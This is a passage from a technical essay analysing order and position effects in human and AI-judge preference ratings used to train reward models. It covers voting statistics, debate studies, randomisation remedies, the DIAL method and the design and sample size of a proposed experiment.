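| Going back | Impossible | Usually possible | Usually possible |
| Time | About two seconds | Often minutes | Often minutes |
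| Correct answer | Yes, with feedback after each trial | For facts, but not for tone | Often a matter of preference |

The lack of a correct answer probably matters least. Hellström's colour patterns and jingles had no correct answer either, and people still gave the later one more weight. Time could matter a lot, because watching for a second or two longer can change whether early or late evidence counts for more. Rereading matters if recency comes from fading memory, since a rater can scroll back up.

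Changing the source of comparisons could correct the weights raters give to the two responses and still leave a position bias. The log-odds of choosing response 2 are w₂q₂ − w₁q₁ + c, where q₁ and q₂ are the responses' qualities, w₁ and w₂ are their weights, and c is the position bias. If changing the source made both weights equal to 1, the log-odds would be the difference in quality plus c. With c at 0.13, raters would still choose the second of two equally good responses 53% of the time.

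The dot task has no counterpart to c. Both pulses always supported the same key, so a preference for "whatever the second pulse supports" would not have favoured either answer. Even a perfect replication with thousands of participants therefore couldn't show whether changing the source removes position bias.

### The best case for transfer

Bagheri and colleagues changed the direction of the dots, and Majidpour and colleagues changed their place on the screen. In both experiments, the recency effect shrank to about zero. Because such different changes had the same result, the cause might be more general than either. If so, the same reduction could occur when raters compare paragraphs, even if reading doesn't use the part of the brain that detects motion.

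Majidpour and colleagues suggest that a break in the evidence may lead people to treat the two pulses as distinct pieces of information and settle on a judgement of the first, which makes them less sensitive to the second. A rater might do something similar with two responses that look nothing alike, judging each on its own terms rather than reading response 2 in the light of response 1. Both responses would then count equally.

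This is a reasonable hypothesis, and it would apply to recency weighting in comparisons as well as to evidence about one response. But any clear break between pieces of evidence might reduce recency, even if they come from the same source. In the Majidpour experiment, the recency effect was mostly limited to trials with no gap, so half a second of blank screen had much the same effect as a change of place. Two responses from the same model are already clearly separated by their panels and openings, so using a second model may not reduce this kind of recency much further.

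### Responses from different models

If the perceptual result also held for ratings of AI outputs, raters would show less recency weighting when two different models wrote the responses than when one model wrote both.

The way people compare similar and dissimilar answers gives some idea of what to expect. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena to see whether the Bradley-Terry model works equally well for related and unrelated models. They added a multiplier, k, to the usual formula:

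log-odds that A beats B = k × (score of A − score of B)

For unrelated models, k is 1. It was 1.37 for two versions of the same model, 1.26 for two sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other pairs from the same company. Votes between related models are therefore more lopsided than their scores imply. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, compared with the 60.3% expected from their results against other models. A smaller set of votes from 2025 also supports this, though less strongly.

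Bakshi and colleagues explain this with correlated noise. How well voters receive an answer depends partly on luck, such as whether the prompt suits the model or the voter likes its style. Two versions of one model tend to share this luck, so it cancels out when people compare them, which makes the real difference clearer. If unrelated models share no luck, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 between the luck of two versions.

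What this means for order effects depends on where the order effect enters, and Bakshi and colleagues don't address that. Suppose first that reading a response last makes it seem better by 0.13, on the same scale as the scores. The advantage then goes inside the brackets, and k multiplies it:

- Between unrelated models, the later of two equal responses wins 53.2% of the time.
- Between two versions of one model, the log-odds are 1.37 × 0.13 = 0.18, and it wins 54.4% of the time.

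Using unrelated models would reduce the lean by about one percentage point. But it would shrink the effect of real quality by the same factor, so the order effect would still be equivalent to 0.13 points of quality. If the order effect comes from something outside the comparison, such as a habit of clicking on the right, k doesn't multiply it. Using unrelated models would then make the problem slightly worse, because the habit would stay just as strong while the effect of quality shrank.

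Ties are a better reason to use different models. Voters called a tie in 44% of votes between versions of one model and 35% of votes between unrelated models. If a labelling tool forbids ties, order can most easily decide the cases that voters would have called ties. But the gain would be small. Suppose two responses are equally good, and people choose the later one in 60% of the cases they would have called a tie and in 50% of the rest. The later response would win 54.4% of the time between versions of one model and 53.5% between unrelated models.

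Under the direction-of-comparison account, using different models could even make the order effect larger. In the earlier bread example, the good explanation that both responses shared cancelled out, and response 2 won 45% of the time. If different models explained the chemistry in completely different ways, nothing would cancel out, and response 2 would win 60% of the time.

There is little direct evidence. In the randomised comparison by Kirk and colleagues, responses from several models appeared on one screen, and panel D still had an advantage. Position bias can therefore persist when the responses come from different models. The experiment had no condition in which one model wrote all four responses, so it doesn't show whether the bias would have been larger in that case.

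AI judges provide a more extreme case. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which language models chose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film. The descriptions came from very different sources, one from a person and the other from a model, and the judges saw each pair in both orders. Across 27 runs with usable records of position, the share of choices that went to the first description ranged from 11% to 92%. In the median run, the judge chose the same position in both orders for 40% of the pairs.

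Żatuchin also tested whether position bias changed when the judge itself had written the model's description. On average it made almost no difference, with position deciding 42% of the pairs with the judge's own text and 41% of the pairs with another model's. But these averages cover only four comparisons, and the results varied widely. For Llama 3.1 70B, position decided 72% of the product pairs that included its own text and 26% of those that didn't. The source can clearly interact with a particular judge's position bias, but there is no sign that changing the source reliably reduces that bias.

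### Labels from different raters

The dot experiments tested how one person combines evidence from two sources, so their results don't predict the effect of using more raters. If ten raters compare the same pair, each of them still reads both responses in some order, and their votes are added up by a formula rather than combined by any one person.

We can use statistics to predict how order would affect a majority vote. Suppose raters who never talk to each other vote on two equally good responses. They all see the responses in the same order, and each has a 53.3% chance of choosing the second. That figure comes from the data of Wang and colleagues, and using it here assumes that order caused the entire preference for the second response.

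With 25 raters, the second response needs at least 13 votes to win a majority. It gets 13.3 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 across groups, so it wins in about 63% of groups. With 101 raters, it needs at least 51 votes and gets 53.8 on average. The standard deviation is only about 5, so it wins in about 75% of groups.

The last two columns of the table show what happens when response 1 is slightly better, so that 52% of raters would choose it if order had no effect.

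| Number of raters | Response 2 wins when the two are equal | Better response wins without an order effect | Better response wins with the shared order effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 52% | 49% |
| 25 | 63% | 58% | 45% |
| 101 | 75% | 66% | 40% |
| 1,001 | 98% | 90% | 21% |

Adding raters normally makes the better response more likely to win, but here it favors the worse one because the order effect is slightly larger than the difference in quality. If 70% of raters would prefer response 1 without the order effect, the same effect lowers its share only to about 67%, and a majority vote among many raters still picks the better response almost every time.

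The voting rule also affects what a reward model learns. If developers keep every vote on the two equal responses as a separate label, the model learns a false gap of 0.13 in log-odds. If they keep only the majority's choice, the false gap grows to about 0.53 with 25 raters and 1.08 with 101. Real differences between close responses grow by roughly the same factor, so majority voting makes the effects of both order and quality look more certain without making order more important relative to quality.

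The 53.3% figure is probably too high for individual raters, because it describes the final labels in the Wang data, each of which combined several people's opinions. If each label were a simple majority vote among three people, each person would only have to choose the second response about 52.2% of the time to produce that figure. At that rate, the second response would win the majority about 59% of the time with 25 raters and 67% of the time with 101.

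The solution is to vary the order among the raters of each pair. If about half of the 25 raters see response 1 first and the rest see response 2 first, the order biases cancel, and equally good responses win about equally often. This works even if the raters are all alike.

Choosing different kinds of raters could also help. If the lean towards panel D comes from reading left to right, as Kirk and colleagues suggest, people who read right to left might lean the other way. If they made up a third of the raters and leaned equally strongly, the average lean would fall from 0.13 to about 0.04. But this explanation is untested, and a developer would have to know how each group leans to get the mix right.

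Varying the source alone doesn't seem to remove the bias. The people in the Kirk experiment came from dozens of countries and ranged in age from 18 to over 65, but as a group they still favoured one panel. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports a similar result for choices from lists. People showed position bias even when they chose independently and the lists were in random order, and they showed more of it than the AI agents in the same experiment.

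Raters can also share errors that have nothing to do with order. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged scientific claims after reading a debate between two AI models. Group votes combining these judgements were right 62.5% of the time, one of the study's best results, but individuals in the same data were right about 61% of the time, so voting added very little. If three people are each right 61% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, their majority should be right about 66% of the time. There were too few groups to say whether the shortfall is real.

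### Critiques, fact checks and debates

A rater may see evidence about a response besides its text, such as a fact check, the result of running its code, or a critique by another model. This case is the closest match to the dot experiments, because the rater combines successive pieces of evidence about one question. If the perceptual result carried over, a rater should reach the same verdict whether the critique came before or after the response.

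But the pulses in the dot experiments always agreed, and a fact check is most useful when it disagrees with the response. The belief-adjustment model predicts the largest order effects when the evidence conflicts. Suppose a rater starts with a belief of 0.5 that a claim is true, a persuasive paragraph supports the claim with a strength of 0.6, and a fact check opposes it with a strength of 0.9.

- If the paragraph comes first, belief rises to 0.80 and then falls to 0.08.
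- If the fact check comes first, belief falls to 0.05 and then rises to 0.62.

A rater who has just seen a nearly conclusive fact check shouldn't start believing the claim after reading a well-written paragraph, and many wouldn't. But the example shows that more reliable evidence doesn't necessarily reduce the order effect, since in this model a stronger fact check makes it larger.

Statistically, the order shouldn't matter, even if the critique repeats a mistake in the response. Many people in the experiments on correlation neglect missed this kind of overlap. Missing it makes people overconfident, but doesn't by itself make them favour the first or the last piece of evidence.

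Debates between AI models offer the best evidence on how order affects people's judgments when the arguments come from separate sources. In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides who is right. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave 369 people one debate each about a detective story. The two sides took turns over six speeches, which people had to go through in order. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second.

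That is a very large primacy effect. The first speaker won 63% of the time when it was right and 59% when it was wrong, even though the other side always had the last word. If the result is sound, having two separate sources argue the case does not remove the order effect.

The experiment can't separate the effect of order from the effect of the story. It used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order. The true side spoke first in two and second in the other two. Liu and colleagues regard this as balanced, but it means they compared one pair of stories with another.

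Accuracy also varied widely between stories. Among people who explained their decisions, it was 72%, 66%, 51% and 29%. The published numbers fit best if the true side spoke first in the two stories with the highest accuracy. The speaking order may have helped people on those stories, or the stories may have been easier and the true side came first in both by chance. There are six ways to pick two stories out of four, so even if order had no effect, the true side would come first in the two easiest stories one time in six. The reported p-value, below 0.001, was calculated as if each of the 369 people had judged a different case.

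Carro and colleagues cite earlier research on debates in which judges favoured the second speaker. When speakers take turns, the second can answer the first one's argument, so this advantage may come from having more information rather than from being read last. To avoid this problem, Carro and colleagues had both models write their arguments at the same time and produced each debate in both orders.

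*When Order Matters* (2026) found the opposite pattern in debates involving only AI agents. When a strong model spoke before two weaker models rather than after them, it had more influence and the final answers were more accurate on all four benchmarks. The agents influence one another as they talk, so the effect involves more than reading order. Still, order mattered even though the source changed with every speaker.

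Tool results may create a slower order effect, because a rater who sees a tool fail early may stop trusting it. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) tested this with people who checked AI-generated suggestions. After seeing three errors at the start, they were slightly more likely to change suggestions that were already right, but the effect was so small that it may have been spurious. People's general attitude to AI seemed to matter more. Sceptics caught more errors but also changed more correct suggestions.

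Nobody seems to have run the same kind of test with critiques, showing some raters a critique before the response and others the same critique afterwards. Until someone does, it is safest to assume that critiques can produce order effects like any other text.

### Comparisons from separate tasks

Developers can also take their comparisons from separate prompts instead of collecting many on the same one, but it is doubtful that this would prevent carryover. Each item in the translation data was a separate piece of text, and scores still drifted towards the previous score. The perceptual result would instead suggest that carryover stops when the topic changes.

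The statistical case for separate tasks is much stronger, as the overfitting in InstructGPT shows. The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine contain far less information than 36 unrelated comparisons, because if response A beats B and B beats C, the ranking already implies that A beats C. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all the prompts together, a single pass through the data used each response for up to eight updates. The reward model could then memorise which responses won instead of learning what made them good.

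The researchers solved this by grouping the pairs by prompt, with this loss:

loss for a prompt = −(1 / number of pairs) × sum of ln P(chosen response beats rejected response)

The sum covers every pair in the ranking. Dividing by the number of pairs stops a ranking of nine responses, which has 36 pairs, from having six times the influence of a ranking of four, which has six. Handling all the pairs in a ranking together also takes less compute, because the model can process each of the nine responses once instead of eight times.

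Lambert describes this grouping as typical practice. Some later methods don't split the ranking into pairs. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) compares three ways to train a language model on ranked responses: using only the best and worst, splitting the ranking into all its pairs, and learning from the ranked choices directly. Splitting the ranking into all its pairs took much longer and gave the worst results.

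Grouping the pairs prevents overfitting, but it doesn't remove an order effect. Suppose the response at the bottom of the screen gains 0.13 against each of the other eight. All eight of its pairs then contain the same gain, so averaging them doesn't reduce it. If that response happens to be the only one with a bulleted list, the reward model gets eight labels that slightly favour lists because of where the response appeared on the screen.

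If eight comparisons come from eight separate prompts and the order is random each time, the response with the list benefits from its position about four times and suffers about four times, so the order effect mostly averages out. But if the tool always puts the response with the list second, the order effect again biases all eight labels in the same direction, even if the prompts are unrelated.

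Separate tasks therefore help for a reason that has little to do with perception. They give a random order more chances to balance out.

### What could a change of source cost?

When the pulses in the Majidpour experiment came from different places, people's accuracy fell short of perfect integration by 0.17 in log-odds, enough to lower it from 75% to about 72%. The likely cause is the time it takes to shift attention, which is not a problem for someone reading at their own pace. But switching between a response, a critique and a table of search results also takes effort, and raters in a hurry may skip some of it.

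The Bagheri experiment suggests a different problem. People were more confident when the directions differed but not clearly more accurate, which would matter if developers gave confident labels more weight. Carro and colleagues got their best human result, 65.3%, by weighting votes by confidence, and in their data the most confident judgements were more reliable. In the detective debates, however, people who gave the highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time. If different sources make raters more confident without making them more accurate, weighting by confidence would give their labels more influence than their accuracy justifies.

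Comparing unrelated models can also require more labels. With a multiplier of 1.37, when two models are close, one decisive vote between versions of the same model measures the gap in their scores about as precisely as 1.9 decisive votes between unrelated models (1.37² ≈ 1.9). Versions tie more often, which reduces the advantage to about 1.6. The multiplier also falls to 1.21 when the analysis includes ties, so the real difference may be smaller. Bakshi and colleagues caution that their results describe models averaged over many prompts and may not apply to a reward model, which scores individual responses. If they do apply, a developer who avoids comparing similar responses in order to reduce a lean of three or four percentage points could need noticeably more labels to learn as much about quality.

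## Which rating procedures cancel order effects, and how could the role of source be tested?

The easiest remedy is to randomize the order separately for each rater, both for the two responses in each pair and for the items in each session. Order still affects individual judgements, but the effects no longer build up in one direction. Most other procedures add precision or address problems that randomizing the order doesn't solve.

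Nobody seems to have tested with raters whether order effects depend on the source of the responses. A good test would take at least 7,000 comparisons, although public data could give a rough answer first.

| Procedure | What it removes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random response order for each rater | Position bias and recency weighting, on average | Noise in single labels | Almost none |
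| Every pair in both orders | The same, within each pair | Ordinary inconsistency | Up to twice as many judgements |
| Position term in the model | Constant position bias | Recency weighting | Recording the order |
| Allowing ties | Some forced guesses | Bias in the remaining choices | Fewer labels with a winner |
| Scoring responses separately | Order within a pair | Carryover and differences in scale | Coarser comparisons |
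| Shuffling items for each rater | Carryover, on average | Noise in single labels | Almost none |
| Practice items | Some early shifts in scale | Influence of the previous item | A few discarded judgements |
| Correcting scores afterwards | Shifts in scale, if the model is right | Whatever the model omits | Strong assumptions |

### Changing the order of the responses

*LLMAdBench* is a good example of current practice. Twelve students and researchers compared pairs of responses, with the left-right order randomised. The developers also shuffled the pairs for each person and never put the same advertised product or company in two consecutive questions.

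Randomizing the order for each rater balances the two orders over many pairs, but not necessarily within each pair. With four raters per pair, all four see the same order for one pair in eight, on average. Assigning two raters to each order balances every pair and requires no extra ratings.

Showing both orders to the *same* rater doubles the number of judgements. In *CodeHOI* (2026), which tests AI-generated hand movements, reversing the order changed the preferences of four recent AI judges in 11.7% to 20.0% of pairs. But using both orders may hardly change the final result. *Joint Consistency* (2026) uses an AI judge's comparisons to pick the best of several attempts at a maths problem. Using both orders instead of one changed its accuracy by only 0.22 percentage points on average, probably because errors partly cancel across the many comparisons it combines.

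A rater may change their verdict for reasons unrelated to order. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge the same pairs again after three days. Their "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test models. A labelling tool that repeats pairs should therefore reverse the order in only half of the repeats. If raters change their minds on 25% of the reversed pairs and 20% of the others, order explains only the five-point difference.

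Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that the most widely used preference data sets rarely contain repeats. They accept that repeating everything would cost too much, so they suggest repeating a small subset.

Using the repeats to remove inconsistent raters can change the results in unexpected ways. In one data set that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed, raters who scored similar prompts inconsistently also rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points out of 100. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Nobody knows whether removing them would make a reward model better or worse.

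Balancing the order also can't recover a preference that the rater never expressed. As Żatuchin notes, a judge that always picks the first text scores exactly 50% in a balanced test, an unbiased result that is useless for comparing the texts.

Adding a position term to a statistical model of the ratings estimates raters' lean toward one position instead of averaging it out. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that, for biases tied to the item itself, the results of the usual statistical corrections mostly reflect the assumptions that went into them. Position avoids this problem because the same response can come first for one rater and second for another, while its length, for example, is the same for every rater.

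An estimate from one screen layout may not apply to another, however. The AI judges in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* usually favoured whichever summary was next to the original article. Moving the article from below the summaries to above them reversed which position three of the four judges favoured.

### Ties and separate scores

When the same four judges could answer "equal", they became less consistent in six of eight settings (four judges, two layouts), even though order matters most when a rater sees no real difference and a tie seems the natural answer. For GPT-5-mini in one layout, the share of pairs with different verdicts in the two orders rose from 27.1% to 39.2%. The judge picked the same position in both orders less often, but it also called many pairs a tie in one order and named a winner in the other.

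Allowing ties worked better when the judges first wrote an analysis of each summary. Together, the two changes cut disagreement between the orders by 44% to 65%, compared with judging the same criteria without either. But with both changes, the same summary won in both orders in only 9% to 29% of cases, compared with 37% to 73% when judges wrote the analysis but could not declare a tie.

Raters may differ in how often they declare ties, though the evidence is thin. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, some raters never declared a tie and one did so for a quarter of the pairs. Those who declared more ties tended to agree less with the group, and the researchers take this as a sign that too many ties hide real differences. A reasonable compromise is to force a choice and then ask whether the rater saw any difference, so that developers can give less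 weight to choices where the rater saw none.

Scoring each response separately removes position bias, since there is no pair, but raters use the scale differently. In the same aesthetic study, raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 out of 5, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Raters also agreed less on rankings than when they compared pairs. Putting each rater's scores on a common scale, as Mathur and colleagues did, corrects constant differences between raters but not changes in how a rater uses the scale during the session.

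### Order within a session

Mathur and colleagues recommend giving every worker a separate random order, which turns the carryover into independent noise. Averaging the scores of 15 workers then reduces that noise to about a quarter of its typical size (1/√15). In the translation data, where all 15 workers shared one order, averaging removed only about a third of the carryover effect.

Shuffling the items does not remove effects caused by the order of the questions. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an experiment in which people labelled tweets as hate speech and as offensive language. They marked 46.6% as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. This matters when raters score helpfulness, correctness and other qualities before choosing a winner. Developers could randomise the order of the questions too, or at least keep it the same for all the responses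 they want to compare.

Practice items, which are standard in research on picture quality, help raters learn the scale before their scores count. The UN telecommunications agency's rules (ITU, 2023) call for discarding scores for about five items at the start of the first session and about three at the start of each later one, according to the software company Fora Soft. With 50 items per session, that is 10% of the first session and 6% of each later one. The practice items should include very good and very bad responses, so that raters see the range.

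Five practice items may not be enough, since the previous score still noticeably influenced the translation scores after more than 30 items. They also can't stop a rater from reacting to the item they have just seen.

Researchers can also correct scores afterwards. Wang and Pananjady use their model of sequential scoring to infer ranks from scores. They multiply the score of item number t by t + 1, which recovers its rank among the items seen so far, apart from noise, and then insert the item at that rank among the earlier ones.

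In the circle experiment, the model gives the fifth circle a score of 2/6, which ranks it below the smaller first circle. The correction multiplies 2/6 by 6 to get 2, and so correctly places the fifth circle second from the bottom, just above the first. In simulations and on the circle data, ranking by the corrected scores often did better than ranking by the raw scores.

The correction suits short sequences and fine scales. By the fiftieth item, one step on a five-point scale covers about ten places in the ranking, so the score is little help in deciding where to insert the item. The correction also relies on raters judging each item against the batch rather than against written standards. Letting raters revise early scores might work better. Wang and Pananjady worry that judges in competitions would abuse this to help a favourite, but that seems a small risk for raters who don't know which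 model wrote what. The extra time this takes is a more serious drawback.

### How DIAL separates order from preference

DIAL (Cai et al., September 2026) applies the position term to many AI judges at once, then adjusts the result to fit a small number of human comparisons.

The first step gives every judge its own score for each model and its own position bias, b:

log-odds that the judge prefers A = score of A − score of B ± b

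Position bias is added to the log-odds of preferring A when A comes first and subtracted when A comes second. Suppose a judge prefers A 80% of the time when A is first and 50% when it is second. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0. Their average, 0.69, is the real preference, which means the judge would prefer A 67% of the time without the bias. Half their difference, also 0.69, is the position bias. Averaging the two percentages instead gives 65%, which is slightly too close to an even split.

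Next, DIAL estimates a ranking that the judges share, while allowing some judges to follow it more closely than others. The simplest version assumes that human scores are proportional to the scores behind this ranking. With 20 models, the human comparisons have to determine only one number, the multiplier, instead of 19 separate differences between scores.

That assumption may be wrong, so DIAL can also let the human data change the shared ranking:

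total loss = loss on human comparisons + λ × loss on AI comparisons

DIAL relies more on the AI judges, and less on people, as λ increases. It uses the λ that should best predict a human comparison left out of the fit.

Cai and colleagues tested the position term by discarding 95% of the judgements in the reversed order. A version that ignored order became much less accurate at predicting human choices, while DIAL stayed stable. In a simulation with no more than 200 human comparisons, DIAL raised agreement with the true ranking from 0.75 to 0.98 (1 is perfect). This was a favourable test, because the simulated humans agreed exactly with the judges' shared ranking. Real people do not always agree with it. For non-English prompts on Chatbot Arena, the shared ranking from all languages clearly failed to match human preferences, and the researchers had to fit a separate one.

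A model of human comparisons could also include a position term if the data recorded the order, but a separate term for each rater would be too imprecise. With 50 comparisons per rater, its standard error would be about 0.28, twice the size of the bias that the human data suggest. A better model would estimate one average position term and let individual raters vary around it.

A constant term would still not capture recency weighting, although this may not ruin the scores. In another simulation, Cai and colleagues varied the position bias from pair to pair while DIAL still treated it as constant. DIAL's error nearly tripled but stayed well below that of the version that ignored order.

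DIAL also includes a test of whether two judges have the same position bias. Using the same method to compare two kinds of response pair, instead of two judges, would show whether the source of the responses affects that bias.

### The missing experiment

Testing the role of source requires defining "source" first. "Same source" could mean that one model wrote both responses, and "different sources" could mean that models from two companies wrote one each.

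To test the role of source, a study could have model X write two responses to a prompt, X1 and X2, and model Y write two more, Y1 and Y2. The same-source pairs are X1 with X2 and Y1 with Y2. The different-source pairs are X1 with Y1 and X2 with Y2. Every response appears once in each condition, so the two conditions contain the same text. No rater should see the same prompt twice.

Other raters would first score each response on its own. The experiment would then use prompts on which all four responses are about equally good, half of them with four good responses and half with four bad ones. Both kinds are necessary because earlier research makes conflicting predictions:

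| Research | Two good options | Two bad options |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Epley | Later one wins | Earlier one wins |
| Englund and Hellström | Earlier one wins | Later one wins |
| Carney and Banaji | Earlier one wins | Earlier one wins |

*When the best appears to be saved for last* (Li and Epley, 2009) bases its prediction on fading memory. *Beware how you compare* (Englund and Hellström, 2013) describes the opposite pattern for options presented side by side, where people tended to prefer the left of two attractive options and the right of two unattractive ones. *First Is Best* (Carney and Banaji, 2012) found that coming first helped even when the options were criminals.

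AI responses usually appear side by side but take minutes to read, so either of the first two patterns is plausible. In an experiment with only good responses, recency weighting could look like position bias.

The labelling tool would choose at random which response to reveal first and whether to put it on the left or the right. Both responses would then stay on screen, as in ordinary rating work, and raters would have to pick a winner. Randomising both order and side separates a preference for the later response from a preference for the right-hand side, which *PRISM-X* could not do.

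The analysis follows from the weighted comparison:

log-odds of choosing the later response = c + m × gap + r × average

The gap is the later response's quality minus the earlier one's. The average is the mean quality of the two, measured relative to a typical response. The term c is the position bias, and m is the average weight that raters give to quality. The term r is the weight they give to the later response's quality minus the weight they give to the earlier one's, so a positive r means recency weighting.

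All three numbers should be allowed to differ between same-source and different-source pairs. The changes in c and r are the interactions of order with source. m must also be allowed to differ because Arena voters separated related models more sharply than unrelated ones.

### How many comparisons would it take?

Suppose the later response wins 53.3% of the time when one model wrote both, and 50% when two models did. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs

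2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.033² ≈ 3,600 comparisons

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The 0.25 is the variance of a choice that is close to even, and the 2 accounts for sampling error in both conditions. Testing a single condition against 50% would take only about 1,800.

This assumes that all the comparisons are independent. If each rater makes 50 and a rater's answers correlate at 0.02, the number has to grow by a factor of

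1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98

That makes about 7,100 comparisons, or 143 raters, per condition. Even a correlation of 0.02 means that a rater's chance of picking the later response typically differs from the average by about seven percentage points.

Having each rater judge 25 pairs of each kind avoids most of this increase, because a rater's personal lean towards the later response then affects both conditions equally and cancels out of the difference. About 3,600 comparisons per condition are then enough again, which requires 144 raters in total. The saving is smaller if raters differ in how much the source affects them.

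The same 7,200 comparisons could also show whether changing the source removes recency weighting, if the weighting is strong enough. With half the pairs good and half bad, there would be an 80% chance of detecting that a 6.6-point gap between good and bad pairs (for example, 53.3% versus 46.7%) disappears when the source changes.

Smaller changes take many more comparisons to detect. If different sources only halve the lean, from 53.3% to 51.65%, each condition needs about 14,400 comparisons even without any correlation.

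### What would count as an answer?

The perceptual finding would carry over if raters gave the later response more weight in same-source pairs and this extra weight clearly shrank in different-source pairs. It would not carry over if r was clearly positive for same-source pairs and the data ruled out any sizeable reduction for different-source pairs. If r was close to zero even with one source, a second source would have no order effect to remove, and the result would provide little evidence either way.

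A drop in position bias alone would be useful to developers, but it wouldn't confirm the perceptual finding, because the dot task had no equivalent of c.

A non-significant order effect with different sources wouldn't show that the effect has gone. Suppose each condition has 3,600 independent comparisons, and the later response wins 53.3% of them with one source and 51.2% with two. The first figure differs significantly from 50% and the second doesn't (p = 0.15). But the 95% interval for the second runs from 49.6% to 52.8%, so most of the original effect could remain. The difference between the conditions isn't significant either (p about 0.08).

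To claim that the effect is absent, the researchers need an equivalence test. They decide in advance what size of effect is too small to matter. If they choose half the original lean, the whole 90% interval must lie between 48.35% and 51.65%. The interval is 90% because the test checks each limit separately at the 5% level. In the example, the interval reaches 52.6%, so they cannot claim that the effect is absent.

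If the true lean is zero, passing this test 80% of the time takes about 7,900 comparisons with different sources if the comparisons are independent, or 15,600 if they have the correlation above. Giving each rater both kinds of pair doesn't help here, because the test concerns one condition rather than the difference between the two.

### What could public data show already?

The *HelpSteer2* data could provide a preliminary test of recency weighting. Wang and colleagues published helpfulness scores and preferences for the same pairs, so the pairs can be sorted by the average score of their two responses. Recency weighting, unlike a constant position bias, should make raters favour response 2 more in high-scoring pairs than in low-scoring ones. With about 2,400 pairs in each of the top and bottom thirds, the analysis could detect a difference of about four percentage points.

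But the result would be hard to interpret. Stronger models may have written response 2 more often, and their advantage may be larger on difficult prompts, where average scores are lower. The lean would then vary with the average score even if there were no order effect. Order may also have influenced the helpfulness scores, and nobody recorded whether raters read response 2 last.

A small amount of new labelling would help more. New raters could judge a random sample of these pairs with the order reversed. The original response 2 should now win about 46.7% of the time if order caused the original lean, or about 53.3% if stronger models caused it. About 450 pairs with a winner would usually be enough to tell which explanation is closer to the truth.

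Chatbot Arena votes cast some doubt on a general preference for the second response. In the Arena data that Cai and colleagues used, people chose response "a" 2,771 times and response "b" 2,659 times. If "a" was on the left of the screen and "b" on the right, the right-hand response won 49.0% of these votes (95% interval 47.6% to 50.3%). If the website also assigned models to sides at random, this rules out a preference for the right-hand response as large as 53%. However, voters declared a tie or called both responses bad in 30% of cases, which may have removed many of the close calls where position matters.

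Arena votes could provide a rough version of the missing experiment. Bakshi and colleagues have already sorted 1.8 million of them by whether the two models were related. With a record of which model appeared on which side, one could compare the lean in votes between versions of the same model with the lean in votes between unrelated models, and split both groups by model strength. The voters didn't choose the models or the sides, which is a major advantage over *HelpSteer2*. But the data don't record which response people read first, and two versions of a model are not quite the same source. Related models also tie more often, so excluding ties could make the lean differ between the groups even if the source has no effect.
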